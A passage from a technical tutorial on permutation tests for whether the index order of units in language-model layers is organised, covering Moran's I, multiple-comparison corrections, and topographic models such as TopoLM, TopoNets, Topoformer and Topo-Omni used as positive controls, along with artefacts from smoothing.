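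Phipson and Smyth found that many published studies in genetics used b/T instead, which rejects a true null hypothesis too often. With T = 20, for example, b/T is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, and this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. b/T can also give a p-value of exactly zero. That would be impossible if the researcher tried every reordering, because the stored order is always one of them.

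With T reorderings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1). Zhu and colleagues used T = 99 in one of their tests of whether two language models had a common origin, so the p-value in that test could not be below 0.01. With T = 9,999, the minimum is 0.0001.

Ties are common when the statistic is a count. Treating them as "at least as extreme" is safe but makes the test slightly conservative, so it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than the stated rate. Zhu and colleagues correct this by breaking ties at random. But the outcome can then depend on a random decision, as Hemerik and Goeman point out for randomised tests in general, so repeating the test may give a different answer.

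### Which reorderings to use

The reorderings should match the symmetry of the part of the model being tested. MLP hidden units get a separate random order in each layer, while residual-stream coordinates get a single random order for the whole model. Zhu and colleagues use both kinds of reordering for models with the Llama architecture.

Using the wrong kind of reordering can make a chance result look highly significant. Suppose the residual coordinates have the same pattern of values in all 32 layers of a model, and a researcher averages some statistic over the layers. Applying one reordering to every layer keeps the 32 copies aligned, so the average varies as much as the statistic for a single layer. Reordering each layer separately lets the chance patterns cancel, so the average varies √32, or about 5.7, times less. A fluctuation of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread)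 would then look like 5.7 standard deviations, and the p-value would fall from about 0.16 to less than one in 100 million.

Sometimes a researcher needs to test only part of the order. In a Matryoshka-style model, training deliberately treats the first eighth of the units differently from the rest, and a full shuffle would only confirm that difference. Shuffling units only within each band that training treats alike tests whether the order inside the bands is organised too. For attention heads that share keys and values, a researcher can shuffle whole groups, and the query heads within each group.

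Hemerik and Goeman's proof requires the reorderings to form a group. The set must include the reordering that changes nothing, the reverse of every reordering in it, and the result of carrying out any two in succession. Shuffles within bands meet these conditions. The set of reorderings that separate all the original neighbours is not a group, because it leaves out the stored order, so the proof does not cover a test that uses only those, even though they may seem better mixed. Hemerik and Goeman warn about a similar restriction, to balanced permutations, which leads to too many false positives and has been used in several published studies.

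### Choosing a statistic

Every statistic gives a valid p-value under this procedure, but each can detect only some patterns, so the statistic should match the claim being tested. In the table, n is the number of units in the layer and k is the number of selective units, meaning those that respond strongly to one kind of input.

| Claim | Statistic | Average over random orders | A pattern it can miss |
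|---|---|---|---|
| Function changes steadily with index | Rank correlation between property and index | 0 | A region in the middle of the layer |
| Selective units stand next to each other | Number of adjacent selective pairs | k(k − 1)/n | Loose clusters with gaps |
| A particular block of m units is specialised | Number of selective units in the block | mk/n | A specialised block elsewhere |
| Neighbours have similar values | Moran's I | −1/(n − 1) | Similarity between units that don't count as neighbours |
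| Similarity fades with distance | Rank correlation between distance and dissimilarity | About 0 | A pattern that repeats at intervals |

**Rank correlation with index** suits claims such as "early indices handle syntax". The researcher ranks the units by the property and takes the difference dᵢ between each unit's rank and its index. Spearman's rank correlation, assuming no ties, is

r = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

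The rank correlation r is 1 if the property increases all the way through the layer and −1 if it decreases all the way. Shuffling is optional because there is a good approximation to the distribution of r under random reordering. Zhu and colleagues convert r to t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)) and look up t in a standard distribution, which gives them p-values far below 1/(T + 1) for any practical number of shuffles T.

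Counting **adjacent pairs** suits claims about categories. If every unit has one of several labels, such as "syntax", "names" or "numbers", the traditional method counts adjacent pairs separately for each label. Lee and Ogburn (2017), in *Testing for Network and Spatial Autocorrelation*, object that this produces several related tests instead of one overall test. Their statistic sums over all neighbouring pairs, adding for pairs with matching labels and subtracting for pairs with different ones. It gives more weight to pairs of rare labels because chance produces them less often. With only two labels, the standardised statistic equals the standardised Moran's I.

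**Counting selective units in a block** can test a claim like the earlier one that units 1,200 to 1,240 form a language region. Suppose 200 of a layer's 4,096 units are selective for language. A block of 41 units then contains 2 selective units on average, and a block chosen in advance has about a 0.3% chance of containing 7 or more. But the layer has 4,056 overlapping blocks of that length, and in a random order about 13 of them will contain 7 or more on average. If the researcher found the block by searching the layer, the test statistic should be the highest count in any block, and the full search must be repeated for every reordering.

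**Moran's I** suits properties with a numerical value. Let zᵢ be the value at position i minus the average over the layer. Let wᵢⱼ be a number that is large if positions i and j are close and zero if they don't count as neighbours. The researcher chooses these numbers, which have nothing to do with the network's weights. If S is the sum of all the wᵢⱼ, then

I = (n/S) × (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ) / (Σᵢ zᵢ²)

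The product zᵢzⱼ is positive when two units are both above average or both below it, so I is high when neighbours tend to be on the same side of the average. In the simplest version, wᵢⱼ is 1 for adjacent positions and 0 otherwise.

The eight scores from the earlier sorting example, 6, 2, 3, 8, 5, 7, 4 and 1, have an average of 4.5. Their deviations are 1.5, −2.5, −1.5, 3.5, 0.5, 2.5, −0.5 and −3.5, and the squares of these add up to 42. The seven products of adjacent deviations add up to −1.75. The double sum counts each pair twice and S = 14, so I = (8/14) × (2 × −1.75)/42 = −0.05. Sorting the scores raises the sum of products to 26.25 and I to 0.71, so even the sorted list does not reach 1. The possible range of I depends on the chosen neighbourhood, and *An alternative to Moran's I for spatial autocorrelation* (2015) derives it exactly.

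Randomly reordering the units gives an average I slightly below zero. The deviations in a layer add up to zero, so if one unit has deviation z, the other n − 1 deviations add up to −z. A randomly chosen neighbour therefore has an average deviation of −z/(n − 1), and the product of the two deviations averages −z²/(n − 1). Adding this up over the layer gives an average I of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.14 for 8 units and −0.0002 for 4,096. *Reyes's I* (2025) uses the same argument for a version that compares compositions, which are lists of shares that add up to a whole. That version would suit units described by the share of their activity from each of several languages.

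This result assumes that no unit counts as its own neighbour, as *Measuring Spatial Clustering via Metropolis-Hastings Diffusion Distance* (2026) notes of the classical formulas. If a researcher gives equal weight to a unit and its two neighbours, a third of the total weight compares units with themselves, and *I* averages about 0.33 in a random order. Comparing that average with zero would wrongly suggest strong organisation. The permutation test avoids this error because every reordering includes the same self-comparisons.

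**Distance and similarity** can be compared without choosing a single property. In *Topoformer*, Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) calculate the correlation between the activations of every pair of units and reverse its sign to measure dissimilarity. They then take the rank correlation between dissimilarity and the distance between the units. A positive result means that nearby units respond more alike. They repeat the calculation with several limits on distance, since a layer could be organised over short distances but not long ones. A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs, but each unit appears in 4,095 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Using a textbook formula that assumes independence would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Shuffling the units instead of the pairs accounts for this dependence.

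Different statistics can give conflicting results for the same network. In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) trained small image classifiers with hidden units on an 11 × 11 grid. In one version, the training loss favoured correlated activations between neighbouring units. Neighbours in this version had more similar incoming weights than neighbours in ordinary networks, and more often had the same type of response to a rotating wedge. But Moran's I, calculated from activations on one image at a time, was negative in this version and near zero in ordinary networks.

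Truong and Hasson explain that training had met its target by making some pairs of units almost perfectly correlated while others were only weakly correlated. The map for any single image may also look rough because correlation ignores a unit's average activity. Two neighbours can rise and fall together from image to image while one is always far more active. Researchers who claim that a layer "is topographic" therefore need to name the property and the statistic.

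### Four selective units among eight

Suppose a layer has eight units, and the four that are selective for French are adjacent. There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight. Five of these form an unbroken block, which can start at position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so p = 5/70 = 0.071.

The usual threshold for a significant result is 0.05, so this layer can't produce one with this statistic, even though its arrangement is as compact as possible. More random reorderings don't help, because the layer is too small. With T = 999, about 71 of them would contain an unbroken block, and p would again be close to 0.07. With five selective units among ten, an unbroken block has a probability of 6/252, or 0.024, which is below the threshold.

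A more specific prediction would also help. If the researcher had predicted in advance that the selective units would occupy the first four positions, only one of the 70 arrangements would fit, and p would be 1/70 = 0.014. This p-value would not be valid if the researcher made the prediction after seeing the layer.

### Two hundred selective units among 4,096

Larger layers have the opposite problem, because chance produces many patterns that look meaningful. In a layer of 4,096 units with 200 selective ones, the probability that two given neighbours are both selective is (200/4,096) × (199/4,095). There are 4,095 pairs of neighbours, so the average number of adjacent selective pairs is

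200 × 199 / 4,096 = 9.7

The same reasoning for three neighbours in a row gives

200 × 199 × 198 / (4,096 × 4,095) = 0.47

runs of three per layer, counting a run of four as two runs of three. A model with 32 such layers would have about 15 runs of three. It would also have about an even chance of containing at least one run of four. Someone who looks through the model for clusters will almost certainly find some, and three adjacent French units in layer 14 are no evidence of a French region.

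The count of adjacent pairs in one layer has a standard deviation of about 3. Fifteen pairs give p = 0.060 and sixteen give p = 0.032, so a single layer needs at least 16 pairs, about 65% more than the average, for p to fall below 0.05. Adding the counts from all 32 layers makes the test much more sensitive. The average total is 311 pairs, and a total of about 340, only 9% more, would bring p below 0.05.

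### Power and effect size

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real pattern. Lee and Ogburn measured the power of their permutation test by simulation. They placed 200 people in a social network, gave each person a value in one of five categories, and let people influence their neighbours for up to three rounds. The test rejected the null hypothesis in 4.8% of simulations without any influence, close to the intended 5%. It rejected it in 36%, 65% and 83% of simulations after one, two and three rounds of influence.

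A test's power depends heavily on the choice of neighbourhood, but Lee and Ogburn stress that its validity does not. In another simulation, they generated related values at the locations of 473 American power plants. The test was almost certain to detect the relation when it used the true pattern of dependence, but was less likely to detect it when it used a rough substitute based on distance.

In a layer of 4,096 units, with adjacent units as neighbours, the standard deviation of Moran's I under random reordering is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Counting every unit up to 25 places away as a neighbour averages over 25 times as many pairs and reduces the standard deviation to about 0.003. The table gives the expected result for two kinds of organisation, in standard deviations above the random average.

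| Organisation in the layer | Only adjacent units count | Units up to 25 places away count |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent units have a correlation of 0.1, others none | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| All units up to 25 places apart have a correlation of 0.02 | 1.3 | 6.4 |

Each test easily detects one pattern but would usually miss the other. A researcher who doesn't know the likely scale of the organisation can run both and correct for having run two tests.

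Weak organisation can still give a small p-value. In an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with its 14,336 hidden units, a Moran's I of 0.02 between adjacent units would be 2.4 standard deviations above the average over random orders and give p = 0.008. But a correlation of 0.02 means a unit's value accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in its neighbour's. In the layer with 200 selective units, 20 adjacent pairs would give p = 0.0014, but only about one selective unit in ten would be followed by another, compared with one in twenty by chance. Calling that a region would be misleading. Reports should therefore give the statistic and its average over random orders as well as the p-value.

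### Many layers and many properties

Testing 10 properties in each of 32 layers requires 320 tests. If every order were random, about 16 tests would have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/320 = 0.00016. To reach a p-value that small, each test needs at least 6,399 reorderings.

Leaving out the added 1 becomes a serious mistake here. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 reorderings each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have a b/T of exactly zero, and they would remain significant after any correction. For the 320 tests on the language model, with 999 reorderings each, the chance of at least one false zero would be about 27%.

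Bonferroni's method is too strict when the properties are closely related. For example, the units that respond to French may largely be those that respond to Spanish, so the two tests are almost the same. It is then better to use the reorderings for the correction. The researcher puts all the statistics on a common scale, applies each reordering to all the properties together, and records the highest statistic each time. The researcher then compares each property's own statistic with these maximums to get its corrected p-value. With this method, closely related properties count as little more than one property. Hemerik and Goeman mention Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's well-known family of such methods among those that their results support.

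These corrections suit a search for individual organised layers. To test the claim that a model's layers are generally organised, it makes more sense to combine the evidence. Zhu and colleagues combine their own tests with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values from L layers and multiplies the sum by −2. Under the null hypothesis, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 2L. If all 32 layers had p = 0.2, none would be remarkable alone, but the combined statistic would be 103, compared with an average of 64 under the null hypothesis, and the combined p-value would be about 0.0015.

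Fisher's method requires independent p-values, so it can combine tests from separate MLP layers, whose units are ordered independently under the null hypothesis. It is not valid for combining tests of different properties of the same units, or tests of residual-stream coordinates in several layers. For the residual stream, a researcher can instead calculate one statistic for the whole model and apply the same shuffle to the coordinates in every layer.

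### What a null result leaves open

If a test finds nothing, the layer may still have organisation too weak to detect. For a layer of 4,096 units, a test of Moran's I between adjacent units has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.04 at the usual significance threshold. A null result is therefore good evidence against a correlation of 0.1 but weak evidence against one of 0.01. Reporting this limit is more useful than reporting only that the result was "not significant".

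Similar units may also be other distances apart in the index, as in a layer that a developer widened by appending a copy of all its units. If a designer laid out 4,096 units on a 64 × 64 sheet and stored them row by row, units directly above and below each other would be 64 places apart in the file. A test along the index would find only the similarity within rows. One can calculate Moran's I separately for each distance from 1 to several thousand, but the correction for multiple comparisons must then cover thousands more tests. It is better to look first for layouts that the architecture or the training code suggests.

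The researcher may also have chosen the wrong property to test. Units whose order is unrelated to how they respond to French could still be clearly ordered by how they respond to sentence length, or by the size of their weights. Testing correlations between whole activation patterns covers many properties at once, but only for the kinds of text the researcher used.

Some forms of organisation can't be detected in a single model. In the W-Asymmetric networks described earlier, an index can keep its role across runs with the same fixed weights, although neighbouring units are unrelated. If we shuffled the units of one such network, the original order would look no different from the shuffled ones. Detecting the pattern requires comparing units with the same index across several networks.

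## Checking the test on transformers trained with and without a spatial layout

A null result for a language model's hidden units could mean that their order is arbitrary or that the test doesn't work. If a programmer accidentally shuffles the table of neighbours along with the measured values, every reordering gives the same Moran's I as the stored order. All T reorderings then count as ties, so p = (1 + T)/(1 + T) = 1, even for a perfectly sorted layer. Another mistake is to average each unit's value with its neighbours' values before shuffling. This makes neighbours alike whatever their stored order, so nearly every layer will give a significant result.

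A researcher can catch such mistakes by running the same code on layers where the right answer is known. In a layer with strong positional organisation, p should be as small as the number of reorderings allows. In layers with an arbitrary order, p should fall below 0.05 in only about one test in twenty.

Topographic models can supply both. Their units are arranged on a sheet, and the training or wiring makes nearby units respond alike. Researchers usually also train the same network without the spatial constraint as a control. Truong and Hasson point out that if a training loss ties similarity to distance across a whole layer, clusters are a requirement of successful training rather than an interesting discovery. This makes the clusters less useful for explaining the brain, but it helps when checking a test because the researcher knows in advance that they should be there.

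### A sheet for each layer's output

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a small GPT-2-style language model with 12 blocks and a residual stream of 784 coordinates. They gave each attention layer and each MLP its own 28 × 28 sheet, whose units are the 784 numbers that the attention layer or MLP adds to the stream. These units are therefore outputs to the residual stream, not MLP hidden units.

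For layer k, let rₖ be the list of correlations between the activations of every pair of units, and let dₖ be the list of inverse distances between the same pairs on the sheet. The spatial loss is

Lₖ = ½ (1 − corr(rₖ, dₖ))

where corr is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. The loss is 0 if similarity rises exactly in step with closeness, about 0.5 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if distant units are the most alike. Training minimises the error in predicting the next token plus 2.5 times the sum of the spatial losses.

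Suppose units A, B and C are in a row. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0.1 between A and C. The inverse distances for these pairs are 1, 1 and 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.02. Reordering the row as A, C, B puts the two most correlated units, A and B, at opposite ends and raises the loss to 0.86. Relabelling the units changes the training loss, so training is no longer permutation-equivariant.

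A layer of 784 units has 306,936 pairs, so to save time, Rathi and colleagues calculate the loss on five randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer at each step. A neighbourhood contains at most 11 × 11 units, or 7,260 pairs.

They also assign the units to random places on the sheet, with a different assignment for each layer. When they trained a version without this step, the same pattern of clusters appeared in layer after layer. The residual stream carries each coordinate from block to block, so a network can satisfy the loss in every layer by repeating one map.

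Anyone using TopoLM as a positive case needs the table of unit positions as well as the weights, because units are assigned to positions on the sheet at random. Of the 783 pairs of units with consecutive indices in a layer, only about 8 would also touch on the sheet. A test along the stored index would therefore probably find nothing, even though the layer is highly organised.

The control had the same architecture, data and settings as TopoLM, but its spatial loss had a weight of zero. Its validation loss was 2.966, against 3.075 for TopoLM. On average, these losses are equivalent to choosing the next token from 19.4 equally likely tokens for the control and 21.6 for TopoLM. TopoLM scored lower than the control on BLiMP, a test of grammar (71% against 76%), but slightly higher on GLUE, a collection of language tasks (68% against 65%).

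### How random is the control?

Rathi and colleagues looked for clusters by giving both models verbs and nouns, calculating how strongly each unit preferred one or the other, and applying Moran's I to the resulting map. They counted units that touch, including diagonally, as neighbours. They did the same with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from 22 people. Because fMRI measures the combined activity of many neurons at each point, they also smoothed the models' activations to imitate this blurring and make the comparison fairer.

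| Map of verb and noun preferences | Moran's I, no smoothing | Moran's I, smoothed like fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Human cortex | | 0.96 |

TopoLM is a good positive case. On a 28 × 28 sheet with these neighbours, Moran's I averages −0.001 over random orders, with a standard deviation of about 0.018. A value of 0.48 is 26 standard deviations above that average.

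The control's value of 0.11 is more puzzling. For a single map, it is six standard deviations above the random average, though it is small next to 0.48 and Rathi and colleagues describe it as a low degree of clustering. An average over several layers would be even less likely to be so high by chance. But if the control's units also have randomly assigned places, the null hypothesis is true by construction, because training never used those places.

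Rathi and colleagues did not compare the control with shuffled orders, which would have helped to explain the difference. If shuffled maps also averaged 0.11, some step in the analysis would be responsible, whereas an average of zero would mean that the control's layout had a pattern that needs explaining. In a second experiment, the control's Moran's I was 0.11 for concrete words and 0.12 for abstract ones, so it hardly depended on what was being measured. This suggests that the analysis is responsible, but three similar numbers from one model are weak evidence.

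Smoothing itself raises Moran's I. A rough calculation, which treats the units' values as unrelated before smoothing, gives about 0.60 for a randomly ordered sheet, which matches the control. TopoLM's smoothed value of 0.81 should therefore be compared with 0.60, not with zero. The cortex's value of 0.96 needs its own baseline because it comes from data averaged over many people, on a different grid where each point has six neighbours.

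The second experiment also shows that the result for a positive case depends heavily on the property tested. When Rathi and colleagues used concrete words such as "goose" and "knit", TopoLM's map of verb and noun preferences had a Moran's I of 0.80. With abstract words such as "clue" and "heal", it was only 0.23, although the units and their positions were the same. A researcher who chose a weakly organised property could wrongly conclude that the test lacks power.

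### Hidden units on a sheet

*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) organises the MLP hidden units. It applies its loss to the first matrix of each MLP, which contains the incoming weights of every hidden unit, and reshapes the list of units into a rectangle as close to square as possible. In GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model with 3,072 hidden units per layer, this gives a 48 × 64 sheet.

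The loss compares weights instead of activations. For each input i, the weights that all the hidden units give to that input form a picture Cᵢ on the sheet. The software blurs the picture by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again, which gives Cᵢ′. The loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ (Cᵢ · Cᵢ′) / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖Cᵢ′‖)

where N is the number of pictures. Each term in the sum is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the blurred picture is a scaled copy of the original. Blurring changes a smooth picture very little, so training favours sheets on which neighbouring units have similar incoming weights.

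In a simplified example, four units in a row have weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3 for one input. Blurring replaces the first two weights with their average and the last two with theirs, giving 2, 2, −2 and −2. The cosine similarity between the original and blurred weights is 0.89. If the middle two units swap places, the weights become 3, −1, 1 and −3, the blurred weights become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the similarity falls to 0.45.

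A factor τ sets the strength of the spatial loss relative to the usual training loss. Deb and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-125M on Wikipedia with τ = 1, 5, 10 and 50. They trained NanoGPT, a model of similar size, on 10 billion tokens of web text with τ = 0.5, 1 and 50. Each set also included a baseline without the spatial loss. They plot every model's BLiMP score against its degree of topography, and describe the scores as comparable to the baseline for GPT-Neo and close to it for NanoGPT. They give more figures for image classifiers, where the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with τ = 50 was 25% below its baseline.

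The paper measures topography by plotting the correlation between pairs of units against their distance on the sheet and subtracting the plot's lowest value from its highest. This "smoothness" score is positive even for a randomly ordered layer, where the plot is flat apart from noise, because the noise makes some points higher than others. We therefore can't call the baseline's score high or low without comparing it with scores for shuffled orders, and the paper's main text doesn't include that comparison.

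Two of their other experiments help to separate the effects of order from those of the units. In one, they set the smallest weights in each model to zero and found that the topographic models lost less performance than the baselines. Relabelling would not change this result, since a weight's size doesn't depend on where its unit is stored. In the other, they shrank the sheets by replacing neighbouring units with fewer ones. Removing 80% of the weights in the organised layers reduced GPT-Neo from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters. The topographic models, especially those with strong topography, lost much less performance from this shrinking than the baseline did.

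Shrinking a sheet makes sense only if neighbouring units are similar, so this second experiment does use the order of the units. Shuffling a topographic model's units, along with all their weights, before shrinking the sheet would test this. Shrinking should then do as much damage as it does to any other disordered layer.

Deb and colleagues also found that smoother models had a lower effective dimensionality, meaning their units' activations varied in fewer independent directions. Dimensionality doesn't depend on the units' order either. The spatial loss thus changes which units a layer contains as well as where they are, so a topographic model differs from its control in both respects. A shuffled copy of a model differs from the original only in the order of its units, which makes it a cleaner comparison.

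### Local wiring in attention

Topoformer, the model by Binhuraib and colleagues, has no spatial loss. It places the query and key dimensions of an attention head on a sheet and replaces the usual score qᵀk with

qᵀMk

where M is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that connects each key dimension to a small pool of nearby query dimensions. A second change restricts the head's output matrix, so that each output depends only on values from nearby places. All the units on these sheets belong to attention. None are MLP hidden units.

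Here the layout remains part of the network after training. Reordering the query and key dimensions in the same way turns M into PᵀMP, which generally gives different scores. Only special reorderings, such as rotating the whole sheet by 90 degrees, leave M unchanged. The spatial losses in TopoLM and TopoNets, by contrast, play no part in the trained network's calculations.

Binhuraib and colleagues trained a small one-layer Topoformer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they changed only the queries and keys, smooth maps appeared in those but not in the values or outputs. When they also restricted the output matrix, the values and outputs became organised too. The data and measurement method were the same throughout, so the analysis does not seem to produce maps wherever it is applied.

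The larger version is a 16-layer BERT, a model that fills in missing words. It averaged 75.3 on GLUE, compared with 76.9 for a control that also had one attention head per layer and 78.1 for a standard model with several. Binhuraib and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between distance and dissimilarity in all 16 layers of both single-head models. The correlation was above zero in every layer of the Topoformer, with the strongest organisation in the queries and keys, and they report no topographic organisation in the control. They shuffled responses only for human brain recordings, where the real correlations fell outside the shuffled range, although the same procedure would have worked on the control.

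Rathi and colleagues later applied their verb and noun test to Topoformer. Its Moran's I without smoothing was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's 0.48, but only about 11% of its units had a significant preference. When they restricted the calculation to connected groups of significant units, Moran's I was −0.51 for Topoformer and 0.52 for TopoLM. Topoformer's whole map was smooth mostly because weak, uncertain preferences varied smoothly. A high Moran's I shows that neighbouring units have similar values, but not that the layer contains regions devoted to verbs or nouns.

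### Adding a sheet to a released model

The models above are small and were trained from scratch. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) instead built their model, Topo-Omni, from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a released model that handles text, images, sound and video.

They inserted a square matrix after every transformer layer to project the layer's output onto a sheet, and used the matrix's inverse to return it to the residual stream. They joined all the layers' sheets into one large sheet. The matrices began close to the identity, so at first the model behaved almost exactly as before. They fine-tuned on 4,364 videos, combining a spatial loss like TopoLM's with a task loss that trained the model to reproduce the original model's video captions.

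The number of units in Topo-Omni's sheet again matches the width of the residual stream. A projection matrix can mix Qwen's coordinates, so these units aren't simply the same coordinates in new places. The finished sheet therefore doesn't reveal an order hidden in Qwen.

The control was fine-tuned in the same way but without the spatial loss. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the two models using ten localizers, which are pairs of stimuli that neuroscientists use to find specialised brain regions. The language localizer, for example, compares sentences with lists of meaningless words. Both models had similar numbers of selective units, and the units were similarly selective. In Topo-Omni these units formed large clusters, but in the control they were scattered in a "salt-and-pepper pattern with no coherent structure". This comparison separates selectivity from position more clearly than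 the others because both models were fine-tuned from the same model and ended up with similar selective units.

| Localizers | Kind of input | Moran's I in Topo-Omni compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, bodies, scenes, objects, written words | Video | Higher for all five, by a large margin |
| Speech, human voices | Sound, with or without video | Higher for both, by a large margin |
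| Language, demanding reasoning, other people's beliefs | Text | Higher for all three, by a much smaller margin |

These values are also averages over islands of significant units. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the smaller margin for the last group to the input. They trained the sheet on tokens from video and sound but ran these localizers on text, so the spatial loss had less direct influence on the responses. Weak selectivity can't fully explain the smaller margin, because the language units had the strongest preference of any group, with a difference in response of 1.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the face units. As with abstract words in TopoLM, a model can be a good positive case for one property and a poor one for another.

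The control did have some small clusters. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute those in the voice maps mainly to the smoothing they applied to imitate fMRI. They did not report a comparison with shuffled orders, which would have shown how many clusters smoothing alone produces. The degrees of freedom in their statistical tests imply that the control had 418 islands of voice-selective units and Topo-Omni had 79.

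They also found that when they suppressed the most face-selective tenth of the units in the part of Topo-Omni that processes images, the model recognised almost no faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. This finding passes the relabelling check. The compact patch only makes the units easier to find on a map, and they note that similar experiments are possible in ordinary models.

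### The comparison that remains to be done

| Model | What counts as a unit | Comparison of the control with shuffled orders |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Output of an attention layer or MLP, the size of the residual stream | None |
| TopoNets | MLP hidden unit | None in the main text |
| Topoformer | Query, key, value or output dimension in attention | None; shuffled data for brain recordings only |
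| Topo-Omni | Projected output of a whole layer, the size of the residual stream | None reported |

None of these four studies directly tests the stored order of MLP hidden units in an ordinary released language model. Topo-Omni's control comes closest. In one analysis, AlKhamissi and colleagues replaced the baseline model's projection with the identity, which leaves Qwen's coordinates in their stored order. If they drew the control's maps this way, the salt-and-pepper pattern is informal evidence that this order is arbitrary. But that evidence concerns residual-stream coordinates in a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, and it lacks a random baseline. The exchangeability proof is still the main support for the claim that the order of hidden units is arbitrary.

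TopoNets offers a practical way to fill the gap, because its sheets contain hidden units. Reshaping a list in the usual way fills the sheet row by row. Two units with consecutive indices are then neighbours on the sheet, except at the 47 places where one row ends and the next begins. A researcher could therefore run exactly the same test, Moran's I between units with consecutive indices, on four versions of GPT-Neo-125M:

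1. **A topographic model with a high τ.** The test should give the smallest possible p-value. The models with lower τ then show how weak the organisation can be before the test misses it.
2. **The same model with its hidden units shuffled.** The units are identical, but the order is random. Out of 200 such shuffles, about 10 should give p below 0.05. A much larger number would mean that the code is wrong.
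3. **The baseline without the spatial loss.** If the code has passed the first two checks, a clear pattern here would mean that one of the premises of the exchangeability proof had failed in practice.
4. **The original GPT-Neo-125M**, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. A null result would now carry some weight, because the same test would have found organisation in a model of the same size and design.

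With 3,072 hidden units in a layer, Moran's I between consecutive units has a standard deviation of about 0.018 over random orders. On a single layer, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.045 between neighbours. Averaging over the model's 12 MLP layers, with a separate shuffle for each, would lower the detectable correlation to about 0.013.

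## Artefacts that make an arbitrary order look organised

The test may pass its checks on topographic models and then give a small p-value for an ordinary language model. This could be because someone sorted the units or because training favoured some indices, but the analysis itself can also make an arbitrary order look organised. Most of the ways this can happen are easy to check for.

### Smoothing

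Researchers who compare models with brains often blur the model's values to imitate fMRI. Blurring makes neighbours alike because their new values come partly from the same units. Suppose a researcher replaces each unit's value with the average of five values: its own and those of the two units on either side. The average for unit 10 covers units 8 to 12, and the average for unit 11 covers units 9 to 13, so they share four of their five values. If the original values are independent and have variance v, each average has variance v/5, and two adjacent averages have covariance 4v/25. Their correlation is therefore

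(4v/25) / (v/5) = 0.8

Units k places apart share 5 − k values, so the correlation falls by 0.2 with each further place and reaches zero at five.

In a layer of 4,096 unrelated values, this smoothing raises Moran's I between adjacent units from about 0 to about 0.8. If the researcher then shuffles the smoothed values, the shuffled orders average about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the stored order seems to be 50 standard deviations above chance. The researcher can avoid this error by shuffling the raw values before smoothing each shuffled list. The shuffled orders then also average about 0.8, so the stored order no longer stands out.

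The comparison also has to include every later step. To draw their maps of selective units, AlKhamissi and colleagues first removed the units without a significant preference, then blurred the rest with a bell-shaped filter four units wide at half its height. The blur turns an isolated unit into a round spot in which 13 units are at least half as bright as the centre. Scattered units can therefore look like small clusters, as they did in the Topo-Omni control. A fair comparison would shuffle the units' selectivity scores, then apply the threshold, the blur and the cluster measurement to each shuffled sheet.

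They used the same filter when they tested whether neighbouring units prefer neighbouring places in the visual field, blurring the activations before recording which place excited each unit most. This filter alone gives adjacent units a correlation of about 0.92 when applied to unrelated values, so a smooth map of preferences is weak evidence unless it is compared with one from a shuffled sheet. Researchers can observe a model's units directly, so they can leave out the smoothing when they don't need a comparison with brain scans.

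Binhuraib and colleagues provide a good model for this kind of control in their analysis of brain recordings. They chose not to smooth the recordings, but aligned each person's brain with a standard template. The alignment software calculates each new point from several nearby original points, which smooths the data slightly. To measure this effect, they shuffled the responses across the cortex before alignment and processed them in the same way as the real data. For a second comparison, they shuffled the responses after all the processing. The real recordings were more organised than either shuffled version.

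Alignment made some nearby points in the shuffled data more alike and others more opposed. These effects almost cancelled in the rank correlation between distance and dissimilarity, so the correlation was close to zero and hid them both. Another statistic might not have hidden them, so a researcher should repeat the control for each statistic and plot similarity against distance. The control also reproduces only the effects of steps after the shuffle, so it misses smoothness already in the data. Binhuraib and colleagues name scanner blur, the pulse and head movement as sources of smoothness that they did not account for.

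A pattern created by smoothing is about as wide as the filter. It looks much the same for every property and layer, and it also appears in an untrained network with random weights.

### Layers stacked into one picture

Some maps show many layers at once. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at 64 points, two in each block, and drew it as a picture with 64 rows and 4,096 columns. It also correlated each coordinate's values between successive points over a large set of texts. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and increased with depth.

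Each block adds its update to what is already in the residual stream, which is enough to make successive values similar along any axis. This continuity has been called unexpected because the residual stream has no privileged basis, but accumulation doesn't require one. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) calculates how much similarity accumulation would produce if the updates were uncorrelated and had equal variance. A coordinate's value after m blocks would then be the sum of m updates, the first l of which were already present after block l, so the correlation between the two values would be √(l/m). This gives 0.82 between blocks 2 and 3, and 0.98 between blocks 31 and 32. Real updates are correlated, and the paper warns against treating its reference value as a null distribution. Even so, simple addition would produce correlations that start high and rise with depth.

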